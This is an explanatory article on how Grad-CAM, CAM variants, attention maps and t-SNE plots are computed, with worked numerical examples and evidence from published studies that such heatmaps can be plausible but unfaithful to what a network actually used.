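# Attention maps, t-SNE plots and Grad-CAM as diagnostics of neural networks: what they show and how they mislead

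## What the three kinds of picture are asked to show

Researchers use Grad-CAM heatmaps, attention maps and t-SNE plots to explain the behaviour of trained neural networks. A Grad-CAM heatmap colours the regions of an image by their estimated importance for one possible answer. An attention map shows how much information a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) takes from each part of its input while processing another part. A t-SNE plot shows a whole dataset as dots, one per input, and tends to put dots close together when the network represents their inputs similarly.

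All three kinds of picture are quick to make and easy to look at. Papers present them as evidence that a model works, and researchers also use them to look for faults in training data, such as wrong labels. How strongly each kind supports these conclusions depends on what information it takes from the network.

### From pixels and words to scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues explain in *Convolutional neural networks* (2018) that a convolutional network slides a kernel, or filter, across this image. The kernel is a small grid of weights, typically 3 × 3. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the kernel's pattern. One kernel may respond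 to vertical edges and another to outlines. A layer has many kernels, so its output is a stack of feature maps. The network then sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. Pooling layers shrink the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, and the next layer applies its own kernels to the result. The patterns grow more complex from layer to layer and the grid gets coarser, but it still roughly records where each pattern occurred.

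Near the end, the network flattens the last stack of maps into one list of numbers. Further layers turn this list into one number per class, the class score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

Training sets the network's weights. The network processes labelled examples, a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. This procedure does not distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, or meaningful patterns from coincidental ones that correlate with the label.

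A transformer works on tokens, which may be pieces of words, pieces of code or patches of an image. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several heads. To update a token, each head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to every token it can draw on, uses those weights to average the tokens' information, and adds the result to the list of the token being updated. The feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "A scared, winged creature", where the model has to predict the next word from the list at "creature", and one head might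 specialise in fetching the adjectives. Attention weights are an obvious thing to plot because attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions (*Sightline*, 2026), although some hybrid models have other layers that do so too.

A feature vector, or embedding, is the list of numbers a layer uses to represent an input. The flattened list in the convolutional network is one example. If two photographs produce the same vector at that point, the later layers give them the same class scores. Photographs with nearby vectors usually get similar scores. These vectors often have hundreds of entries, too many to plot directly, so t-SNE is used to reduce them to two dimensions.

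### What a gradient measures

Grad-CAM relies on gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman displayed these gradients as an image in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They reasoned that in a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear model approximates it near any one image, and the gradients are that model's weights. Large gradients mark the pixels that need the least change to move the score the most.

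A pixel's gradient differs from how much the pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input and the output f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x is responsible for the whole rise. But the output is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and a gradient map would mark x as irrelevant. Smooth functions can show a similar mismatch. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the output rises by 0.993 while the gradient at the end point is only 0.034.

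A small gradient can mean that the network does not use a feature, or that the feature has already had its full effect. To address this, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one. Grad-CAM uses only the gradient at the real input.

### Three different questions

A Grad-CAM heatmap is meant to show where in an image the evidence for a chosen class lay. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016). From a photograph of a cat and a dog, they produced one map for "tiger cat" that covers the cat and another for "boxer" that covers the dog. The heatmaps are coarse, with no finer detail than the last feature maps, which measure 14 × 14 in the networks they used.

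A saliency map shows only location. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell a user how the network uses it. She prints two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Readers cannot see this problem when a paper prints only the map for the correct class.

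An attention map shows only how one layer, or one head in it, mixed its tokens. The weights are read directly from the forward pass, without computing a gradient or referring to the final answer. A token can have a large weight in one layer without affecting the output.

A t-SNE plot shows a collection of inputs rather than a single one. It gives an impression of which inputs the network represents similarly, but does not show which parts of any input mattered. Researchers usually use the class labels only to colour the points afterwards. Misreadings are common. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that research papers often ignore published guidance on interpreting such plots, which includes a warning against treating the gaps between clusters as real distances.

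All three kinds of picture start from a trained network, so they can't show why it learned what it did. The reasons lie in the training data and the training procedure, and a picture can at most suggest where in the data to look.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people.

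*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes an experiment on whether explanation images help people notice that a classifier relies on the wrong feature. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, first without explanation images and then with them. The images were made with LIME, not Grad-CAM. Before seeing them, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

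The faithful map here highlights the snow, which looks wrong because a person would look at the animal. A map that neatly outlined the husky would be plausible but false, and someone who graded explanation methods by how well their maps cover the animal would prefer it. Even the faithful map shows only that the classifier used the snow, not that it learned to do so because of how those 20 photographs were chosen.

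In this experiment the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the fault. Usually nobody knows it, so a strange-looking map may mean either that the network relies on the wrong features or that the method misrepresents a sound network. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that cleanly separated the two.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can't establish faithfulness either. It measures only plausibility, since anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn from these heatmaps when to distrust the answer, and so do better, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness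 is impossible, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input, but there is no settled way to measure that. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect tests with different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

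### Faults in training data

The snow is a misleading cue, a feature that occurs with the label in the training data but is not part of the task. Such a cue can be present even when the labels are correct. Shah, Rahman and Khomh define several other faults in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models* (2024), which studies software engineering data.

- Label noise means wrong labels. Each label is wrong with some probability, the noise rate, and the errors may be random or lean towards particular classes. In a dataset for finding security holes, someone may have marked vulnerable code as safe.
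- Class imbalance means that some classes have far more examples than others. Shah and colleagues regard a ratio of 60 to 40 as moderate and anything from 75 to 25 upwards as severe. In data for predicting software defects, only 5% to 26% of files contain one, and a model can score well there by nearly always answering "no defect".
- Concept drift is a change over time in how inputs relate to labels, so that an input which once deserved one label now deserves another. Shah and colleagues cite work on detecting duplicate bug reports, where methods that researchers had mostly tested on data up to January 2014 did significantly worse on newer reports.
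- Missing preprocessing is the omission of a step that the data needed, such as bringing numerical features to a common scale. A model that learned from rescaled numbers and then receives raw ones is working on inputs unlike any it has seen.

Some of these faults can be found without a picture. Counting the labels reveals an imbalance, which a single heatmap cannot show because it covers only one input. Heatmaps are better suited to finding misleading cues, since a cue such as snow occupies a particular part of the image.

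### A current example

In medical imaging, Grad-CAM is the standard choice among researchers who explain their models. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counts 76 uses of explanation methods in the studies it reviews, including 36 of Grad-CAM and 9 of attention maps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* finds Grad-CAM or a close relative in 21 of 32 studies. Many papers in the wider field offer no explanation of their models. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found explanations in 47 of 127 studies, 31 of those 47 using Grad-CAM, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in only 40 of 213.

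Wang, Fridberg and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Pin Site Image Classification in Orthopaedic Patients with External Fixators*, show how the pictures typically enter an argument. An external fixator is a frame that holds a damaged bone in place by means of metal pins through the skin, and the pin sites often become infected. The researchers trained a convolutional network to sort photographs of pin sites into Group A, with visible signs of inflammation or infection, and Group B, without. (The "attention" in the title is a module that reweights feature maps, not the token mixing of a transformer.)

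The researchers kept 572 of 1,554 photographs and cropped 666 pin sites from them, 201 in Group A and 465 in Group B. Two clinicians assigned the labels by appearance alone, and the researchers dropped the sites where the two disagreed about signs of infection. The paper gives the imbalance as 1 to 3.6, although these counts give 1 to 2.3. To counter the imbalance, the researchers used a loss function that puts more weight on difficult examples. In one version of the network, this raised the share of Group A cases it found from 79% to 90%, but lowered the share of its Group A predictions that were correct from 95.4% to 89.1%. The final network reached 93.2% and 92.5% on these two measures.

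After reporting the scores, Wang and colleagues show Grad-CAM heatmaps for a few photographs next to those of a rival network. They also show Guided Grad-CAM images, which multiply the heatmap by a sharper pixel-level map and do poorly in tests of faithfulness. They observe that their network's heatmap covers the skin around the wound and avoids the metal pin, even where body hair gets in the way, and that this fits the physicians' criteria better. Two t-SNE plots, one each for the training and test sets, show Groups A and B in separate clusters. They take this as a sign that the network has extracted features that distinguish the groups.

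The figures suggest that the network recognises infection by the same signs as a doctor and will do so on new patients, but they don't establish either claim. Agreement with the physicians' criteria is a judgement of plausibility, and the paper reports no experiment that covered the skin or the pin and measured the change in the score. The clusters confirm that the network separates the two groups, which the test scores had already established, but not which features it uses. If most photographs of infected sites had come from a room with different lighting, a network that relied on the lighting could produce the same two clusters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully investigate lighting, equipment or skin colour, and that nobody checked the labels against medical tests. They also treated photographs of different parts of one patient's body as separate images, and describe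 no step to prevent one patient's photographs from appearing in both the training set and the test set.

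## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM extends an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), to networks on which CAM does not work. CAM is easier to understand because every value in its heatmap has an exact meaning.

### Class activation mapping

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for networks that end with global average pooling and one linear layer. Global average pooling replaces each feature map from the last convolutional layer with its average. To get the score for a class, the linear layer multiplies each average by a weight specific to that class and adds up the products.

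Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z the number of positions in a map, and wₖ the weight from map k to the chosen class. The class score S is then

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Both operations are sums, so swapping their order leaves the score unchanged:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

The grid M is the class activation map. Its average equals the class score, so each value shows how much one position raised or lowered the score. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum, so the map's values add up to the score, and they set the linear layer's constant term to zero. To display the map, they enlarge it to the size of the image.

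CAM can't be applied to networks that end in several fully connected layers, as most did at the time. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers, add a new convolutional layer and the pooling step, and retrain on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. VGGnet's error rate rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. A bigger drawback for diagnosis is that the heatmap explains the rebuilt network, which may not have the faults of the original.

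### Replacing the weights with gradients

A network with several layers after its feature maps has no single weight wₖ that links a map to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues estimate such a weight from gradients, so they don't have to change the network. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Run the image through the network, choose a class and take its score S, before the softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of S with respect to every value in the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
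3. Average the gradients over each map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps up and set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)
5. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image, interpolating between the grid points.

On a network that CAM can handle, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, except for the effect of the ReLU, which CAM did not originally have. In such a network, Aₖ(i, j) affects the score only through the term wₖ Aₖ(i, j)/Z, so the gradient of the score with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ/Z at every position. The average gradient αₖ is therefore also wₖ/Z. This makes the weighted sum equal to CAM's map divided by Z, and the rescaling in step 5 removes that constant factor.

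In other networks the gradients vary across positions, and αₖ becomes an approximation that treats all the later layers as linear. Averaging the gradients can then highlight the wrong place. A variant called HiResCAM addresses this by multiplying each gradient by the activation at the same position.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because the fully connected layers after it discard spatial information, while earlier layers respond only to small local patterns. Their heatmaps for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat less accurately the earlier the layer they used.

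The quantity S can be any output that has a gradient, such as a class score, a word in a caption or the answer to a question about a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues asked one model the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" covered the lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered the cap.

Software does not always follow the published method. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations that take the gradient of the probability after the softmax, which also depends on the scores of all the other classes. Others average only the positive gradients. Both are called Grad-CAM, so heatmaps with that label in two papers may have been computed differently.

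### A worked example

Suppose the last layer produces two feature maps of 2 × 2 values (a semicolon separates the rows):

A₁ = [4, 0; 0, 0] and A₂ = [0, 0; 0, 2]

Let the class score be 3 · mean(A₁) − 1 · mean(A₂). The means are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 2.5.

Raising any one value in A₁ by 1 raises its mean by a quarter and the score by 0.75. The same change in A₂ lowers the score by 0.25. These are the gradients, and since they are equal across each map, the averages are also 0.75 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

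0.75 · A₁ − 0.25 · A₂ = [3, 0; 0, −0.5]

The four values add up to 2.5, the class score. Setting the negative value to zero leaves [3, 0; 0, 0], and rescaling gives [1, 0; 0, 0]. The enlarged map has a bright patch in the top left that fades towards the other corners.

The bottom right corner lowered the score by 0.5, but in the heatmap it looks the same as the two corners that had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because these probably belong to other classes in the image. To show the evidence against a class, they flip the sign of the gradients. In the example, the weights become −0.75 and 0.25, and only the bottom right corner remains in the heatmap. Papers rarely include this second map, though it takes very little extra computation.

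Grad-CAM starts from a grid too coarse to show fine position. A 14 × 14 grid over an image of 224 × 224 pixels has one value for every block of 16 × 16 pixels, and the smooth enlargement hides how coarse the grid is. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that this coarseness is why a system they trained with Grad-CAM maps to outline objects missed the thin frames of bicycles.

Rescaling removes the absolute size of the score. If the score in the example were 0.03 · mean(A₁) − 0.01 · mean(A₂), it would be 0.025 rather than 2.5, and the heatmap would be identical. In an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that the network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still covered the dog. They count this as robustness to adversarial noise,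 but it also means that a reader who saw only that map could not tell that the network gave "boxer" almost no probability.

### Guided Grad-CAM

A coarse heatmap over a cat does not show why the network classified it as a "tiger cat" rather than another kind of cat. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel but sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. They enlarge the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the image and multiply it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation result. In their example, the product, called Guided Grad-CAM, highlights the cat's stripes and pointed ears.

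Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for "boxer" as for "tiger cat", so the class-specific part of a Guided Grad-CAM image comes from the coarse heatmap, which masks that picture. The stripes appear because they have strong edges and lie inside the highlighted area. Their presence is therefore weak evidence that the network used them to distinguish a tiger cat from other cats.

### Other ways to weight the feature maps

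Many later methods build on Grad-CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose or analyse such methods. The heatmap is still commonly a weighted sum of feature maps, and most of the papers differ in how they set the weights, which layer they use and how they evaluate the result.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones, in which each position has its own coefficient. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues proposed this in *Grad-CAM++* (2017) to stop small objects from fading. In their example, a pattern covers 15, 4 and 2 positions in three feature maps of 80 positions each, and the gradient is 1 wherever the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives these maps the weights 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern nearly vanishes although the network responds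 to it just as strongly. Lerma and Lucas computed the Grad-CAM++ coefficients for 10,000 images and found that nearly all of them are close to ½. Rescaling the heatmap removes any constant factor, so in practice Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients left out.

Score-CAM (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the image, and bases the map's weight on the class score of the masked image. Wang and colleagues had noticed that Grad-CAM can give its largest weight to a map that contributes little. In one example, the map with the highest of three weights raised the score least when they kept only the region it highlighted. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they kept only the half of the pixels that the heatmap rated highest and measured how much the class score fell. The average drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for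 Grad-CAM. This test gives Score-CAM an advantage because it closely resembles the way the method picks its weights. Score-CAM is also slow, since every feature map needs its own run through the network.

*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) sets each feature map to zero in turn and uses the relative fall in the score as that map's weight. In the worked example, removing A₁ takes the score from 2.5 to −0.5, a fall of 3, so its weight is 3/2.5 = 1.2. Removing A₂ raises the score to 3, so its weight is −0.2. The finished heatmap here matches Grad-CAM's, but the two can differ on a network with nonlinear later layers.

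Eigen-CAM produces the same heatmap for every class. It projects the output of the last convolutional layer onto its first principal component, the direction in which the values vary most. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020) report a localisation error of 47.67% on VGG-16, against 56.51% for Grad-CAM, although they scored Eigen-CAM on all the images and the other methods only on correctly classified ones. Even so, a method that doesn't use the network's answer can evidently locate objects well, so good localisation is poor evidence that a heatmap explains the answer.

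Finer-CAM, a more recent variant that Eshghi and colleagues review, explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes instead of a single class's score, so features the classes share cancel out. For two species of bird, it would play down the shared wings and beak and highlight the markings that differ. Eshghi and colleagues conclude that no weighting rule yet combines faithfulness, fine detail, light computation and applicability to all models.

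### Transformers and text

A vision transformer has no feature maps. It has a token for each image patch and usually a class token, which has no position in the image. To apply Grad-CAM, programs discard the class token and arrange the patch tokens in a grid that matches the positions of the patches. Each token is a list of numbers, and the numbers at the same position in every list together serve as one feature map. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) warns that the grid is only for display and does not imply that the transformer itself represents space this way. Taking the tokens from a different point in the network can also change the heatmap substantially.

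The class token causes a further difficulty. *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) explains that the classifier in the original design uses only this token after the last block. The patch tokens at that point do not affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the heatmap is blank. A program must take the tokens from an earlier point or, like *Attention Guided CAM*, compute gradients for the attention weights, which still correspond to specific patches. Transformers that average their patch tokens before a linear layer do not have this problem. They end with the layers that CAM requires, and *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) applies the original CAM formula to these models without retraining.

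Grad-CAM needs less adjustment for text when the model is convolutional. The filters slide along a row of word vectors instead of across a grid of pixels, and the heatmap is a strip with one value per word. *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline* (2020) applies this method to sentences from legal documents. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019), each filter picks out one short run of words. If the filter's gradient is positive, the method multiplies it by the filter's value and gives the product to every word in the run. For example, if a filter with the value 2 and the gradient 0.5 picks out "not very good", each of the three words receives 1, including "very". A word's total is the sum of the products it receives from all the filters whose runs contain it.

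### The original evidence

Most of Selvaraju and colleagues' tests of Grad-CAM compared the heatmap with an object's position or with people's judgement, and only one compared it with the network's behaviour.

The Grad-CAM paper tested localisation on ImageNet by keeping the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum, drawing a box around the largest connected part and comparing it with the box that annotators had drawn. With VGG-16 and one guess per image, Grad-CAM's error was 56.51%, compared with 57.20% for CAM and 70.92% for c-MWP, which passes probabilities backwards through the network. The narrow lead over CAM is weak evidence of better heatmaps, because a wrong class counts as an error in this test and the network rebuilt for CAM misclassified about three percentage points more images. When the networks had five guesses, CAM had the lower error, at 45.14% compared with 46.41%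 for Grad-CAM.

The pointing game tests whether the brightest point of a heatmap lies on an object of the right class. Selvaraju and colleagues made it harder by computing maps for the network's five most likely classes and allowing a method to reject a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was absent from the image counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. The new rule penalised c-MWP, which tends to highlight arbitrary regions for absent classes. It also relied on each map's maximum before rescaling, which readers of a published heatmap don't see because every map is rescaled to a maximum of 1.

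Both tests measure localisation, so a faithful heatmap of a classifier like the one that relied on snow would score poorly on them. One of Selvaraju and colleagues' own checks also suggests that localisation error is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Using the absolute value of each gradient, which erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it, lowered the error from 59.65% to 58.19%. They note that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so mixing up classes in a heatmap has little effect on the score.

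The human study used photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object. Crowd workers, 43 in total, saw explanation images for 90 image-category pairs and had to say which of the two categories each one depicted. Each image received nine ratings. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone, while guessing would give about 50%. Adding the heatmap therefore made the pictures more specific to a class. But the workers knew nothing about the network's calculations, and any method that outlined the named object would have helped them just as much.

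In a second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers could identify the better network from its explanations, but guided backpropagation alone produced most of this effect. The ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed to the workers.

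Only the occlusion test measures faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of an image at a time and recorded how much the class score changed. They then compared the resulting map with each method's heatmap using rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the regions in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 photographs, the average correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

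Grad-CAM did better than the other methods, but a correlation of 0.25 is weak. Many regions ranked high but changed the score little when covered, or ranked low but changed it a lot. In a later version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues report a much higher correlation, 0.60, for a model that answers questions about images, against 0.42 for guided backpropagation. Occlusion is an imperfect standard, since a photograph with a blank square is unlike any image in the network's training data. The result also depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and preferred 35 because it balanced sharp results with a smooth appearance.

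## Why Grad-CAM can highlight regions the network did not use

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of the gradients over the whole map. The layers that follow may use one part of a map and ignore another, but Grad-CAM applies the same weight to both. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that Grad-CAM can therefore highlight places that had no effect on the class score.

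### One weight for a whole map

Suppose a network has one 2 × 2 feature map, followed by a linear layer that multiplies each of the four values by its own weight and adds up the products. For one photograph and one class, let the map A and the weights W be

A = [1, 0; 3, 0] and W = [2, 0; 0, 0]

The class score is 2 · 1 + 0 · 3 = 2, and all of it comes from the top left. The bottom left has the strongest response in the map, but the network multiplies it by zero.

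The gradient of the score with respect to each value is that value's weight. The four gradients are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM's map is therefore

0.5 · A = [0.5, 0; 1.5, 0]

After rescaling, the bottom left has the value 1 and the top left 0.33, so the heatmap is brightest in a region the network did not use.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient:

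[2 · 1, 0 · 0; 0 · 3, 0 · 0] = [2, 0; 0, 0]

These values add up to the class score, which is 2. Grad-CAM's values also add up to 2 here, but only by coincidence. If the bottom-left value of A were 7 instead of 3, the score would still be 2, but Grad-CAM's values would add up to 4.

Averaging the gradients can also hide differences in sign. With the weights [2, 0; −1, 0], the bottom-left position, whose activation is 3, lowers the score by 3. Grad-CAM still makes it the brightest position because it multiplies every activation in the map by the average gradient, 0.25, which is positive.

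Draelos and Carin prove that if a network ends in one linear layer, each value in its HiResCAM map at the last convolutional layer is the amount that position added to the score, leaving aside the linear layer's constant term. Networks such as VGG-16 have several layers after the last feature maps, and neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee for them.

To see how much the averaging matters in practice, Draelos and Carin trained versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one linear layer without average pooling. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, which contains photographs of 20 kinds of object. For every kind of object, Grad-CAM's maps differed from the locations the networks had used. In the DenseNet, the average distance between the two was 2.80 for aeroplanes and 0.70 for potted plants. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, as the proof guarantees, so the comparison is not an independent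 test of HiResCAM.

Grad-CAM's unfaithful maps often looked better than HiResCAM's. When 42 crowd workers compared the two methods on 250 image-class pairs, they judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM's highlight as the bigger one in 71% of judgements and HiResCAM's in 14%. In the ResNet, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines, at 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM.

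Grad-CAM can mislead someone looking for faults in the data, either by missing regions the network used or by highlighting regions it did not use. In one photograph, Grad-CAM highlights only a potted plant, while HiResCAM shows that the network also used other parts of the scene, so Grad-CAM could hide a misleading cue. In two chest scans with lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs. A researcher with only the Grad-CAM maps might search the training data for a cue that the network did not use.

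### A network with a blind strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use part of the image. On ImageNet, they trained a version of VGG16 whose last feature maps measure 14 × 14. In the next layer, they fixed at zero every weight attached to the bottom nine rows of these maps. Each position in a late layer responds to a large patch of pixels, so the top five rows still carry some information from further down the image. Only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the class score. The correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

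Each test image shows one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. To make the first 100 images, called STACK-MIX, the researchers joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another. To make the second 100, called STACK-GEN, they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on another, then cropped each picture so that one animal lay mostly in the strip.

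For each heatmap, they divided the norm of the values in the strip (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the norm of the whole map. A blank strip gives 0%, and a uniformly bright heatmap would give about 49%. The methods included XGrad-CAM, which multiplies the gradients by the normalised feature map before averaging, and Opti-CAM, which searches for the weights that keep the class score highest when the heatmap masks the image.

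| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the strip to some extent. Grad-CAM usually highlighted it much more faintly than the rest of the image, since a ratio of 22.7% corresponds to only about 5% of a map's squared brightness. But the ratio varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points on STACK-MIX. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniformly bright map would have.

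Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did only a little better than Grad-CAM. They use no gradients, but like Grad-CAM they give each feature map a single weight. The fault therefore lies in using one weight per map, however a method calculates it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler, untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the maps are zero, so the network cannot use that half, and all the other weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position, even in the lower half, exceeds a positive bound that grows with the brightness of the image at that position. The expected value is positive partly because the ReLU removes the negative values that would otherwise cancel the positive ones. The theorem does not cover trained networks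 or networks with several layers after the feature maps, so the evidence for those comes from the experiment.

### Where averaging does no harm

The fault does not arise at the last convolutional layer of standard ResNets, GoogLeNets and DenseNets. These networks end with the layers that CAM requires, so averaging the gradients loses nothing, and HiResCAM produces the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM. The fault can occur if a program uses an earlier layer or reads the last layer's values before the ReLU. Whether Draelos and Carin's objection applies to a published heatmap therefore depends on which network and layer it comes from.

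The problem also affects other tasks. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) describes the same inaccuracy in a version of Grad-CAM for networks that label every pixel, and proposes a version of HiResCAM to replace it. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM to explain a detector of animals in aerial photographs. Both methods combine gradients and feature maps at each position. The animals are often small or partly hidden, so averaging the gradients across positions could easily lose them.

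HiResCAM also has a weakness, which appeared in the masked network. Its heatmap was always blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% could not affect the score. Pixels in the rest of the blank area could affect it through the upper rows of the grid. Draelos and Carin's proof is about positions in the grid, and each position responds to a larger patch of pixels than the block it covers in the enlarged heatmap.

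Even a map that is exact about the class score can mislead about the network's choice between classes. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, point out that the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. In the worked example for Grad-CAM, the feature maps were A₁ = [4, 0; 0, 0] and A₂ = [0, 0; 0, 2], with the weights 3 and −1, and only the top left was bright. Suppose we add 5 to the weight of A₂ for every class. Every class score rises by 2.5, so all the probabilities stay the same. But the heatmap for this class becomes

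3 · A₁ + 4 · A₂ = [12, 0; 0, 8]

with a second bright patch in the bottom right. This patch shows evidence that raises all the classes equally. A map of the difference between two class scores, such as Finer-CAM's, avoids the problem because the added amount cancels out.

### Layer, grid and scale

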